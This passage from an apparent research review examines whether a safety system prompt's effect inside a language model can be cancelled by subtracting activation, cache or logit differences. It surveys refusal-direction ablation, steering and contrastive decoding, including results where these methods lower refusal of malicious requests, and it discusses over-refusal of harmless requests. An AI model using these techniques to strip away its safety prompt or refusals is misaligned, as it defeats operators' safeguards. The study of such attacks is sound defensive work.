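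A prompt's relevance to the task doesn't reliably predict its effect either. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) put task instructions or random words before the texts they gave to three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Relevant instructions did not consistently make the resulting vectors more useful for the task, and random words sometimes improved them.

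### The same displacement in different contexts

Even if a prompt shifts every activation by the same vector at one layer, later layers may respond to that vector differently for each query. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, using simple facts about which of three points are linked. The model had to say whether two particular links were both present, so each link mattered to the answer only if the other was present.

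The researchers measured how adding the first link changed the output of one attention head. They then added that vector to the head's output in two contexts, one with the second link and one without it. Before the edit, the correct answer was "false" in both. A later head responded more strongly when the second link was present. The squared length of its response was larger by a factor of 1.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.53 in Qwen3-14B, so the typical response was about 18% and 24% longer. The effect is clear but moderate, and the researchers had first fine-tuned both models on similar problems.

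Another of their experiments supports subtraction. Here the original models answered either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. The researchers averaged the difference between the activations for the two questions and applied this fixed edit at an early layer, from the digit to the end of the input. In each model, the edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers and kept the answer correct on all 512 where they had the same answer.

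The edit turned "true" into "false" for some prompts and "false" into "true" for others. Adding a fixed vector at an early layer can therefore reproduce an instruction whose effect on the answer depends on the query, because later layers compute how the instruction applies to each query. If a safety prompt worked the same way, subtracting its vector early enough might undo even a conditional rule.

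But the conditions were unusually favourable. The two questions differed by one digit, every prompt followed the same template, and only a few tokens came after the digit. A system prompt, by contrast, comes before everything the user writes, and its cache entries stay available at every layer.

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied the last token of an instruction in OLMo-2 models. This token comes before the query, so its activation doesn't depend on the query. When they copied this activation into a run that contained the query but no instruction, the model became more likely to give the answer that the instruction called for. Copying it at two layers at once had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of copying it at each layer alone. This interaction is between layers, not between prompt and query, but it matters for testing subtraction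 because a correction that does almost nothing at any single layer could still have a large effect when combined with corrections at others.

### Why conditional rules should produce interactions

Many safety instructions apply only under a condition. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of models that can use software tools, included one in its system prompts: if a request "seems to violate privacy regulations or data protection policies", the model should explain why it can't comply. This rule should affect a request for a stranger's medical records but not one for a weather forecast.

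To follow such a rule, a model has to represent the rule, judge whether the request meets the condition, and combine the two. It can represent the rule before reading the request, so that representation can be the same for every query, but the judgement depends on the request. At a token after the request, the shift may contain a fixed part, which reflects that there is a rule about privacy, and an interaction, which appears only when the rule applies.

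A model could also appear to follow a conditional rule when the shift is constant. Suppose it starts with refusal log-odds of 0 for harmful requests and −8 for harmless ones:

| | No prompt | Shift only if harmful | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 (50% refused) | 4 (98%) | 4 (98%) |
| Harmless | −8 (0.03%) | −8 (0.03%) | −4 (1.8%) |

The two prompts have almost the same effect on behaviour. In a test with 50 harmless requests, we would expect about one refusal under the constant shift and none under the conditional one. Subtracting the constant shift of 4 restores both original scores. The conditional shift, however, averages 2 if half the requests are harmful. Subtracting that average leaves the harmful requests with a score of 2, at which the model still refuses 88% of them.

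A constant shift can imitate a conditional rule only when the model already places the relevant requests closer to refusal than the others. This is plausible for a general rule against harmful requests, because chat models learn in training to recognise and refuse many of them. It is less plausible for a bank's rule against discussing its competitors, which is unrelated to harm. A constant shift cannot imitate a prompt that makes the model more likely to refuse some requests and less likely to refuse others, such as one that forbids legal advice but allows detailed questions about medicines.

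In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers to yes/no questions from false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and false answers scored higher than true ones along the original direction. Adding a fixed vector would change both scores by the same amount, so it couldn't have caused this reversal.

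### Conflicting instructions and long conversations

The effect of one instruction can also depend on another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines an instruction as active only if it doesn't conflict with one from a source of higher authority. Under this definition, a user's request to ignore privacy rules should have an effect if the system prompt doesn't mention privacy, but no effect if the system prompt forbids sharing personal data. The effects of the two instructions therefore don't add up in a model that behaves as intended.

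Real models are also sensitive to order. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions in the same message. Of the replies that followed one or the other, 72% to 95% followed the first, depending on the model. The first instruction's advantage shrank when the two were in separate messages. In the Qwen models, putting the first instruction in the system message did not protect it. If each instruction added its own fixed vector, the order would make no difference, since a + b equals b + a. These results describe behaviour and don't show where in the model the order takes effect.

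*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) used linear probes to detect conflicts between instructions in a model's early layers. Conflicts between system and user instructions occupied a different part of activation space from conflicts involving social cues such as authority. Because a conflict depends on both instructions, a signal of one suggests that their effects interact. But Zeng did not test whether the activation shifts from the separate instructions add up to the shift from both together.

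Long conversations cause further changes. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and asked it questions about consciousness and about general facts. Accuracy stayed high on general facts, at 95.0%, but fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness. In the activations, the direction separating true answers from false ones still did so for general questions, but reversed for questions about consciousness. For this experiment, the researchers had fitted the direction so that it would still work under the opposite-day instruction.

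The change depended on the role the model was playing. When the conversation was an argument between two sides, the activations swung back and forth as each side spoke. A story that the model had clearly written as fiction changed them much less. Adding the same vector also sometimes had opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. If this also happens with refusal, a correction measured at the start of a chat could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction later.

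None of these studies measured how a safety prompt's shift changes with a second instruction or over a long conversation, and none compared conditional safety rules with unconditional ones inside a model. Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment is the closest, but it measured only behaviour. The four-way comparison that Xu used for personas and tasks could fill part of this gap if the two factors were a safety prompt and a conflicting instruction.

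### Which safety prompts come closest to a constant shift?

Subtraction is most likely to work for a short, general instruction to be careful, in a model that already separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The attacker would need to know the instruction's exact wording and measure the shift it causes on the same kinds of request that the correction will be used on. Subtraction is easier for a single question with no other instructions than for a conversation. Correcting an early layer may work better than correcting a late one, provided the correction covers every later token that the prompt has affected.

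The effects of a system prompt and its context are less likely to add up as the prompt gains conditions, exceptions and permissions, because each one makes the right change to the activations depend on the request. That change can also depend on whether the user has given conflicting instructions or discussed a rule's topic at length. Many prompts in real use combine several of these features. For example, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 contains rules on many subjects, and users can add their own instructions at any point in the conversation.

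## What happens when a prompt's effect is subtracted?

Xu ran the most direct test of subtraction, using personas instead of safety prompts. The effects of a persona and a task were nearly additive at some points in the model, but subtracting the persona's shift from the activations barely changed the answers.

### Where persona and task add up

Xu wrote four prompts for every combination of persona and task. For Warren Buffett and a book recommendation, they were roughly:

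| | Baseline task | Task of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline persona | As a thoughtful person, give advice to someone facing a difficult decision | As a thoughtful person, recommend a book |
| Persona of interest | As Warren Buffett, give advice to someone facing a difficult decision | As Warren Buffett, recommend a book |

The persona shift is h(persona alone) − h(neither), and the task shift is h(task alone) − h(neither). If the two effects add up, the activation for the combined prompt should be

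h(neither) + persona shift + task shift

and the error in this prediction is exactly the interaction.

One set of prompts combined 4 short personas with 3 tasks. Another combined 8 longer ones, such as a doctor who "considers differential diagnoses without alarming the patient", with 6 tasks. To find out whether the interaction matters, Xu gave the model the combined prompt, replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the additive prediction, and measured the KL divergence from the unedited model over ten tokens. The medians for Gemma-2-2B were:

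| Layer | Short personas, last prompt token | Short personas, first answer token | Long personas, last prompt token | Long personas, first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | | |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.072 | 0.017 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.229 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 1.371 | | 0.518 | 0.157 |

Xu treats a value below 0.1 as close to no change. By that standard, the additive prediction works in the early and middle layers, and it works into deeper layers at the first answer token than at the last prompt token. Results were similar in two small Qwen models, where medians for the short personas ranged from about 0.02 to 0.12 across the early to later layers.

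The interaction itself was not small. At layer 14 of Gemma, the combined shift and the sum of the separate shifts had a median cosine of 0.874 at the last prompt token. Two vectors at that angle must differ by at least

√(1 − 0.874²) ≈ 0.49

times the length of the combined shift. Xu notes that the interaction can be long even where the substitution does little harm, and suggests that normalisation before the next layer may absorb some of the error.

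Another possible explanation is that later layers could have repaired a faulty activation using the persona and the task, which were still in the prompt. That would explain why the divergence was almost zero at layer 6, when most of the network was still to come. Substituting h(neither), which contains neither shift, at the same place could help test this. If that also caused little divergence, the low values would reflect the choice of site more than additivity.

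### Subtracting the persona

Xu then tested subtraction on 24 combinations of the long personas with tasks asking for a review of a plan or design. Xu used the measure described earlier, which checks whether an 80-token response contains any word typical of the persona. Xu chose these words before running the experiment.

The edit subtracted the persona shift from the activation of the last prompt token at one layer. By the definition of the interaction,

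h(both) − persona shift = h(task alone) + interaction

so with no interaction, the edited activation would be identical to the one for "a thoughtful person" doing the same task.

| Condition | Responses with a persona word | Average number of different persona words |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in the prompt, no edit | 16 of 24 | 1.21 |
| Persona in the prompt, additive prediction substituted | 14 of 24 | 0.92 |
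| Persona in the prompt, persona shift subtracted | 15 of 24 | 0.96 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 | 0.08 |

Subtracting the persona's shift left the persona almost intact, while deleting the persona's text removed nearly every trace of it. The edit meant to preserve the persona scored slightly lower than the edit meant to remove it, so differences of this size are probably noise. The persona survived just as well when its shift was missing, so the 14 responses in the second row can't show that the additive prediction carries the persona's content, though Xu takes them as a sign that it does.

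### Putting the persona back

In the reverse test, Xu removed the persona from the prompt, leaving "a thoughtful person", and tried to restore the persona's effect by inserting an activation. Without the insertion, the median KL divergence from the model with the persona was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at the last prompt token reduced it by about 7%, to 2.84.

Xu also inserted the true activation from the run with the persona. That activation has no interaction error, but inserting it reduced the divergence by only about 13%, to 2.64, so a better vector would have helped very little. Inserting predictions at more layers didn't help either. The divergence was 2.81 with three layers and back up to 3.04 with seven, perhaps because holding so many activations fixed stops information about the persona from flowing through the network normally.

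Xu's explanation is that the model keeps attending to the persona's words as it writes, so a vector at one token can neither replace nor cancel them. This fits the earlier point that a prompt's entries remain in the key-value cache. Loos and Eberle (2026) provide separate evidence in *KV-Cache Patching* that the cache can carry such influence. They fine-tuned models to adopt habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, then had them generate answers using the original model's cache. Most of the habits disappeared, and the tokens of the system prompt and chat template had an outsized influence.

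Xu's result may not carry over to safety prompts. The three models have 3 billion parameters or fewer, all the conversations were a single turn in English, and the subtraction changed one token at one layer. A persona also affects word choice throughout an answer, whereas a safety prompt may have much of its effect in the first few words, when the model starts to refuse or comply. A single edit that changes this start may therefore change the rest of the answer. But the safety prompt stays in the cache, so the model could still refuse partway through.

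### Editing every token

Several studies have made broader edits. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) made vectors for instructions such as "answer in lowercase" or "format the output as JSON". They ran many requests with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in activations at the last input token. This average is b(S) for an instruction in the user's message. They then edited one layer at every token, in four models with up to 9 billion parameters.

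Without the instruction or the vector, the models met the format requirements about 10% of the time, by accident. The vector alone raised this to about 30%, and the written instruction alone raised it to between 60% and 90%. The vector therefore reproduced roughly a quarter to two fifths of the written instruction's improvement. This is much more than Xu's single edit achieved, although the two studies measured different things.

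The edit for format instructions wasn't a pure translation. Let u be the unit vector along the average shift, and t the average component along u when the instruction is present. Stolfo and colleagues changed each activation a to

a + (t − a·u) u

This sets the component along u to t, whatever it was before. It works like ablation with a nonzero target, so it moves some activations further than others.

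The vectors did worst when part of the instruction changed from request to request. For example, one instruction required the answer to end with a particular sentence, which was different for each request. The vector was an average over many such sentences, so it did not represent any specific one, and it did little to make the model produce the right one. A safety prompt that prescribes a specific reply for each kind of request would probably pose the same problem.

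Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector for the instruction not to mention a word and found that the word was among the output tokens the vector favoured. Adding the vector made the word more likely. To keep the word out, they had to subtract the vector for including it.

This suggests that the shift at the last token partly represents what an instruction is about, not only what it demands. Suppose a system prompt forbids a word, and someone tries to cancel the rule by subtracting the average shift it causes. Adding that shift makes the word more likely, so subtracting it would tend to make the word less likely, which would reinforce the rule. Stolfo and colleagues did not test this case. A general instruction to be careful may behave differently from a ban on one word, but many safety prompts name the topics they forbid.

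Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried to counteract system prompts that were still in place. The prompts told a model to hide a mistake from the user it had affected, or to be dismissive toward people in distress. They collected answers under these prompts and under honest or compassionate ones, and trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. They then steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, both far larger than Xu's models, along the classifier's direction.

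They compared three kinds of edit:

- adding the same vector to every activation
- moving activations on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary to a fixed target on the right side
- reflecting activations on the wrong side across the boundary, so that those furthest from it move the most.

On Llama, all three raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, and compassion to between about 71 and 78. Herbster and colleagues describe these scores as close to those under a well-behaved prompt. Steering can therefore largely overcome an instruction that is still in the model's context, at least for broad traits like these.

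The uniform vector did the most damage. It lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, while reflection preserved them best. In conversations of five or ten turns, the uniformly steered model also repeated itself more, and in the conversations about distress its answers became less coherent over time. This makes sense if some tokens need no correction, because a fixed vector changes their activations anyway and the model then generates later text from the result.

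However, an edit can overcome a prompt without cancelling its effect. Herbster and colleagues also applied the honesty direction to a version of Llama whose score on an honesty benchmark had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. An edit that only undid the damage would have returned the score to 56.3%, but the two selective methods raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. They pushed the model toward honesty regardless of why it was dishonest. Testing only whether a trait has recovered can't distinguish such a push from a true subtraction.

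### Editing the cache

If a prompt acts through the cache, the cache is the natural place to correct its effect. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, tested whether the cache alone is enough to deliver a prompt. Two 8-billion-parameter models answered 700 questions with background text either in the system message or supplied only as precomputed cache entries. The two methods agreed on every question. So in principle, the right change to the cache could undo any system prompt, provided it also corrected the entries for the user's message.

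Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edited the cache to make small models reason step by step in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. They averaged the difference in cached keys and values between prompts whose examples showed reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only answers. They added this average to the entry for one token, across all layers, before the model began its answer. Ordinary activation steering repeats its edit for each new token, and the effects can build up as later layers and tokens process them. Cache steering avoids this buildup because it makes a single edit, and a cache entry stays fixed once the model has computed it.

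Without random sampling, accuracy rose in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by less than 3 percentage points. This shows that the approach can influence an answer, but it is far from replacing or removing a prompt.

Pustovit compared cache steering directly with text. The aim was to make models write more defensive code, with error handling and checks on the input. Pustovit took the difference between the cached values for careful and careless code examples and added it to the values for a new input. A score from 0 to 9 counted defensive features in the answers to 15 programming tasks:

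| Model | No steering | Cache steering | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 1.93 | 3.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.47 | 2.47 | 3.80 |

Pustovit calls the effect about half as strong as the text's. Measured from the unsteered score, it is 43% of the text's improvement in both models.

Increasing the strength did not close the gap. Beyond a certain point the scores fell, and Qwen stopped producing valid code. When Pustovit used the cache to supply facts and a writing style at the same time, the strength that had worked best for coding reduced Qwen's accuracy on factual questions from 72.5% to 40.5%. Weaker steering left accuracy unchanged but had less effect on style.

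Keys were harder to edit than values. Most current models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the difference between keys from two positions reflects both their content and their positions. When Pustovit added such differences to the keys as well as the values, only 27% of the output was coherent. This is a problem for subtraction too, because correcting the values alone would change what later tokens receive from the prompt's entries without directly changing how strongly those tokens attend to the entries.

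Both studies added an effect to the cache. Neither tested subtracting an effect from entries that already contain it, which cancelling a system prompt would require.

### When context and steering offset each other

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of how much steering it takes to offset a given amount of context. They treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist". By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a belief after seeing evidence are the log-odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence. In the theory, context supplies evidence and steering changes the starting point, so both move the same quantity:

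log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples in the context, m is the steering strength, and b is the model's initial leaning. The constants a and γ convert steering and examples into log-odds, and α (between 0 and 1) makes each further example count for less than the last.

The theory makes three predictions. As examples accumulate, the probability of a matching answer should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). It should follow another S-shaped curve as steering increases. And because the two effects add, steering should change the number of examples at which the model switches from one behaviour to the other. That number is where the log-odds equal zero:

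N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, if b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the switch comes at 16 examples without steering. Steering by +1 brings it forward to 4 examples, and steering by −1 delays it to 36.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using up to 128 examples of yes/no answers that matched one of five personas. The theory's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas. The correlation for the switching points was 0.97. Negative steering delayed the switch, but enough additional examples overcame the steering.

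If the same rule held for safety prompts, steering that subtracts 4 from the log-odds of refusal would cancel a prompt that adds 4. But Bigelow and colleagues found that steering has a predictable effect only within a limited range of strengths, so a long or forceful enough context could have a larger effect than steering can offset.

The theory is less informative about individual queries. The researchers fitted it to probabilities averaged over many contexts, and report that it describes those averages better than it describes the raw data. An average can follow the equation closely even if the same steering vector shifts the log-odds by 1 for one question and by 7 for another. The theory also assumes that steering shifts the log-odds equally for every input, which is the additive hypothesis. Its evidence concerns prompts that give example answers, whereas a safety prompt gives instructions.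 In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, the steering vectors had no clear effect.

Even a perfect offset would not return the model to its earlier state. Suppose 64 examples add 8 to the log-odds of "yes" and steering subtracts 8. The model is now as likely to say "yes" as it was with an empty context, but the examples are still in the context and can still affect the length of its answer or its response to a different question.

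### Subtracting predictions

A prompt's effect can also be removed after the last layer, from the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, used this to reduce false refusals, such as a model declining to explain how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program). They found that prompts emphasising safety made the problem worse. Their method, Self-Contrastive Decoding (Self-CD), runs the model twice at each step, with the safety prompt and without it. If z(S) and z(none) are the two sets of scores, the adjusted scores are

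z(S) − k [z(S) − z(none)]

where k sets how much of the difference to subtract.

With k = 1, this reduces to z(none), the output of the model with no safety prompt. In Shi and colleagues' tests at k = 1, the refusal rates of all four models matched those without the prompt to the last decimal. The method needs no additive hypothesis, because it measures the difference separately for every query and token, and the unprompted run has its own cache, which the prompt never entered. But at k = 1 the unprompted run already produces the same output, so the subtraction is unnecessary.

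When k is greater than 1, Self-CD does more than remove the safety prompt's effect. Suppose the score for starting with "Sorry" exceeds the score for "Sure" by 3 with the safety prompt and by 1 without it, so the prompt adds 2 to the gap. Subtracting that 2 once (k = 1) leaves "Sorry" ahead by 1, as it was without the prompt. Subtracting it twice (k = 2) puts "Sure" ahead by 1, so the model answers a question that it would have refused without the safety prompt.

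Shi and colleagues set k well above 1. Across eight models, the models refused about 37% of the harmless questions on one benchmark with the safety prompt, 21% without it and 5% with Self-CD. After comparing how four of the models answered dangerous questions, they concluded that Self-CD had hardly reduced safety.

Newer tests are less reassuring. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, ran Self-CD on more recent models and compared it with their own method, Adaptive Contrastive Decoding (AdaCD). The figures are average refusal rates over three sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous and three sets of malicious ones:

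| Model | Requests | No system prompt | Self-CD | AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless | 32.6% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| | Malicious | 99.3% | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmless | 41.2% | 36.5% | 33.0% |
| | Malicious | 99.7% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless | 14.8% | 8.7% | 7.9% |
| | Malicious | 99.4% | 93.4% | 99.7% |

With Self-CD, the models refused fewer malicious requests than they did with no system prompt. Self-CD therefore removed both the prompt's effect and some of the caution the models learned in training.

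AdaCD tries to avoid this by choosing between subtraction and addition. It replaces the safety prompt with an extreme one, "Please refuse to answer me!", and again compares the model's predictions with and without it. If the unprompted model also ranks the refusing token at or near the top and is confident in its own choice, AdaCD adds the difference, which makes refusal more likely. Otherwise it subtracts. When Qi and colleagues always subtracted, the average refusal rate for malicious requests across the three models fell from 99.6% to 97.5%. When they always added, refusals of harmless requests rose from 19.2% to 48.0%.

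The adaptive rule in effect uses the unprompted model to classify each request, much as MoDaH classifies each cell before correcting it. That works when the unprompted model already refuses nearly everything malicious, as these three did. But if the model would answer a harmful request without a prompt, the rule classifies that request as harmless, so AdaCD would subtract the prompt's effect and make an answer even more likely. Operators most need a safety prompt for such requests, and the benchmarks contained very few of them.

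### Subtracting an average bias

Batch calibration also works on a model's predictions, but it uses an average over many queries instead of a separate difference for each. Researchers developed it for questions with a fixed set of answers, where a model may favour "no" or option B whatever the question. As Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) describe it in *RBCorr*, batch calibration averages the log-probability of each possible answer over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. This is mean-centring, as in batch correction, with one offset for each answer.

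Bhatt and Ivanova compared batch calibration with two alternatives. Contextual calibration, an older method, estimates the bias by giving the model an empty question such as "N/A". Their own method, RBCorr, takes the averages from a separate set of about 100 questions in which every answer is correct equally often. On a set of yes/no reading questions, the base Llama-3.1-8B model was 59.0% accurate. Contextual calibration raised its accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, batch calibration by 26.5 and RBCorr by 28.9. On multiple-choice questions about the humanities, batch calibration and RBCorr changed accuracy by less than 1 point, while contextual calibration lowered it by 10.

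So a constant offset can account for a large share of a model's errors, and subtracting it can help a lot, but the right offset depends heavily on the circumstances. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections measured with one prompt format to another, keeping the model and the questions the same. Only 65 of 624 transfers kept at least 80% of the benefit. The formats differed considerably, since some included worked examples and others only the question, so corrections might transfer better between two similar safety prompts.

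These methods remove a model's total bias rather than the part that comes from the prompt. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 3 for harmful requests and −7 for harmless ones, and a safety prompt adds 2 to both, giving 5 and −5. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average is 0, so batch calibration would change nothing, although the prompt has moved every score. If 90% of the batch is harmless, the average is −4, and subtracting it gives 9 and −1. The model would then refuse more readily than with the safety prompt alone. Isolating the prompt's contribution would require the paired design described earlier, which runs the same requests with and without the prompt.

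## What do refusal directions show about cancelling a safety prompt?

There is strong evidence that, in many models, a single direction in the activations controls whether the model refuses. If safety prompts work only by moving a query's activations along that direction, an attacker could cancel a prompt without measuring the shift it causes. There is much less evidence that this direction accounts for a safety prompt's whole effect, and one result is direct evidence against it.

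### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests, recorded its activations shortly before it began to answer, and took the difference of means:

r = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests)

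Topic and wording vary within both groups, so their effects mostly average out, and what remains is the difference between the groups. Ablating this direction made the models far more likely to comply with harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga. Both edits require access to the models' internals.

The refusal direction does not depend much on which requests go into the averages, at least in one Llama model. *RAS* (2026) computed it from five different sets of prompts and found an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between the resulting directions.

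But the construction contains no information about a constant prompt shift. Let b(harmful) and b(harmless) be a system prompt's average shifts for the two groups. If researchers compute the refusal direction with the prompt in place, they get

r(S) = r + b(harmful) − b(harmless)

If the additive hypothesis were true, the two shifts would be equal and cancel, so the refusal direction would be the same with or without the prompt, whatever the shift's size or direction.

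This gives a test of the hypothesis, and Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, ran an experiment that comes close to it. They computed refusal directions while a system prompt told the model to refuse everything, then ablated those directions with the prompt gone. The figures are shares of harmful requests that the models complied with:

| Model | Direction computed without the prompt | Direction computed under the prompt |
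|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 84% |

The two columns differ only in how the researchers computed the candidate directions. In both, an automatic procedure chose the best of many candidates with the prompt present. If the prompt had shifted every request in the same way, the columns would be identical, so it must have shifted harmful and harmless requests differently, most clearly in the Qwen models. How much the shifts differed is uncertain, because even a small change in the candidates could lead the procedure to choose a different one. A prompt to refuse everything is also more extreme than an ordinary safety prompt.

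### A safety prompt can outlast ablation

In the example at the start, the safety prompt acted only along the refusal direction, so ablation wiped out its whole effect. Arditi and colleagues found something different in Llama-2. After they had removed the refusal direction, the models still complied with far fewer harmful requests when their standard safety prompt was present:

| Ablated model | No system prompt | Safety prompt |
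|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% complied | 22.6% complied |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |

The safety prompt lowered compliance by 54 to 59 percentage points in models that could no longer use the refusal direction. Much of the prompt's influence must therefore come through something other than that direction. The same comparison showed little difference in Qwen models, whose default system prompt is neutral. This suggests that the safety wording matters more than having a system prompt, although the two model families may differ in other ways.

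We can't tell from these numbers what fraction of the prompt's effect survived, because we'd also need to know how much the prompt changed the models before ablation. Llama-2 refuses almost everything harmful even without a safety prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that the 7B version complied with none of their 100 harmful questions, with or without one.

One plausible explanation is that the ablated model follows the safety prompt as it would any other instruction. A model told to avoid harmful content can write a harmless answer or change the subject without using whatever mechanism it learned for refusing. Reading the answers would help test this, because a lower compliance rate does not show that the model refused in its usual way.

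### Comparing the prompt shift with the refusal direction

A more direct approach is to compare the two vectors. Let b be the average prompt shift and u the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The shift splits into two parts:

b = (b·u)u + rest

where the rest is at right angles to u. The share of the squared length that lies along the refusal direction is the square of the cosine between b and u. With a cosine of 0.3, for example, the share is 9%, and 91% lies outside.

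Three measurements would show how much of a safety prompt's effect works through the refusal direction: the cosine between that direction and the change the prompt makes to the activations, the share of the change that lies outside the direction, and how much of the prompt's effect returns when researchers add only the part along the direction to a model with no prompt. No published study appears to report any of these for a written safety prompt.

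Zheng and colleagues come closest to comparing the safety prompt's shifts with a refusal direction, but they don't report the cosine between them. Their refusal direction is also not a difference of means, and it lies within the first four principal components, where the cosine could be higher than in the full space. For example, if a shift has a length of 2 along the refusal direction, 2 along a perpendicular axis within those components, and 4 outside them, its cosine with the refusal direction is 0.71 within the components but 0.41 in the full space.

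Better measurements exist for personas. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, averaged the difference in activations between system prompts that told a model to be compliant and prompts that told it to be the opposite. The resulting vector had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so about 3% and 8% of its squared length lay along that direction. Adding the vector still cut the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen. It also made more than half of Llama's answers incoherent or otherwise unusable.

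Zhong and Li infer from the small cosines that the persona does not suppress refusal by directly cancelling it. The cosines alone can't establish this, because a long vector with a small cosine can still move an activation substantially away from refusal. For example, a vector of length 20 with a cosine of −0.18 moves it 3.6 units away.

Their interventions are more informative. Adding the refusal direction back in early layers did not restore refusal in either model. Adding it in late layers raised Llama's refusal rate to at most 66% and returned Qwen's to its original level. So the persona can apparently block refusal after the model has computed it. However, the researchers did not match the strength of the added vector to the amount the persona had removed along the refusal direction, so the experiment does not show what restoring exactly that amount would do.

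They also ablated the persona direction. Ablating it right where they had added the vector returned Llama's refusal rate to 97%, but this was almost guaranteed because it removed what they had just added. Ablating it slightly later restored the rate to 86%, and ablating it later still restored it to only 50%. Ablating a random direction had no effect. The weaker recovery at later layers fits the earlier point that these layers turn a constant shift into effects that a fixed correction no longer matches.

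*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared wordings that a model refused with versions that presented similar content as a question and then affirmed it. It then added the whole remaining difference in activations, rather than a single direction, to the second kind across a block of tokens. This restored refusal in 12 of 13 cases without any change to the prompt's text. The result shows that a difference caused by context can control refusal, but not how much of that difference lay along the refusal direction. The study also varied the wording of a request, not a system prompt.

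A fairly simple experiment, still missing, would measure the average shift a safety prompt causes in a model's activations, then add all of that shift, only the part aligned with the refusal direction, or only the rest to the model without the prompt. Testing each version on safe and unsafe requests would show whether the aligned part reproduces the prompt's effect on refusal. The Llama-2 results suggest that the rest would matter too.

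### More than one way to refuse

A low cosine with one refusal direction would not prove that a prompt shift has little to do with refusal, because models seem to have several such directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They describe each region as a cone, made up of all the combinations

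λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₖuₖ

where the vectors u are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

If a safety prompt shifted activations equally along five such vectors, the shift's cosine with any one of them would be √(1/5), or about 0.45. Someone who measured only one vector would conclude that 80% of the shift was unrelated to refusal, when all of it promoted refusal.

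The directions also vary with the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, while ablation showed that several components remained. The paper's explanation is that all the categories share a core of features, and each also has its own features that affect the style of the refusal.

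*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar mixture of shared and separate directions when it compared refusals of dangerous questions with refusals of questions the model doesn't know the answer to. Editing the shared directions might therefore make a model guess more often as well as answer more dangerous questions.

These results explain how steering along one direction can change refusal in general even though refusal has many components. They also make it harder to tell whether an edit has cancelled a safety prompt. A system prompt with rules about weapons, privacy and medical advice could shift activations along a different mixture of components for each topic. An edit could then return the overall refusal rate to its level without the prompt, but fail to undo the shift for each topic.

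### Recognising harm and refusing it

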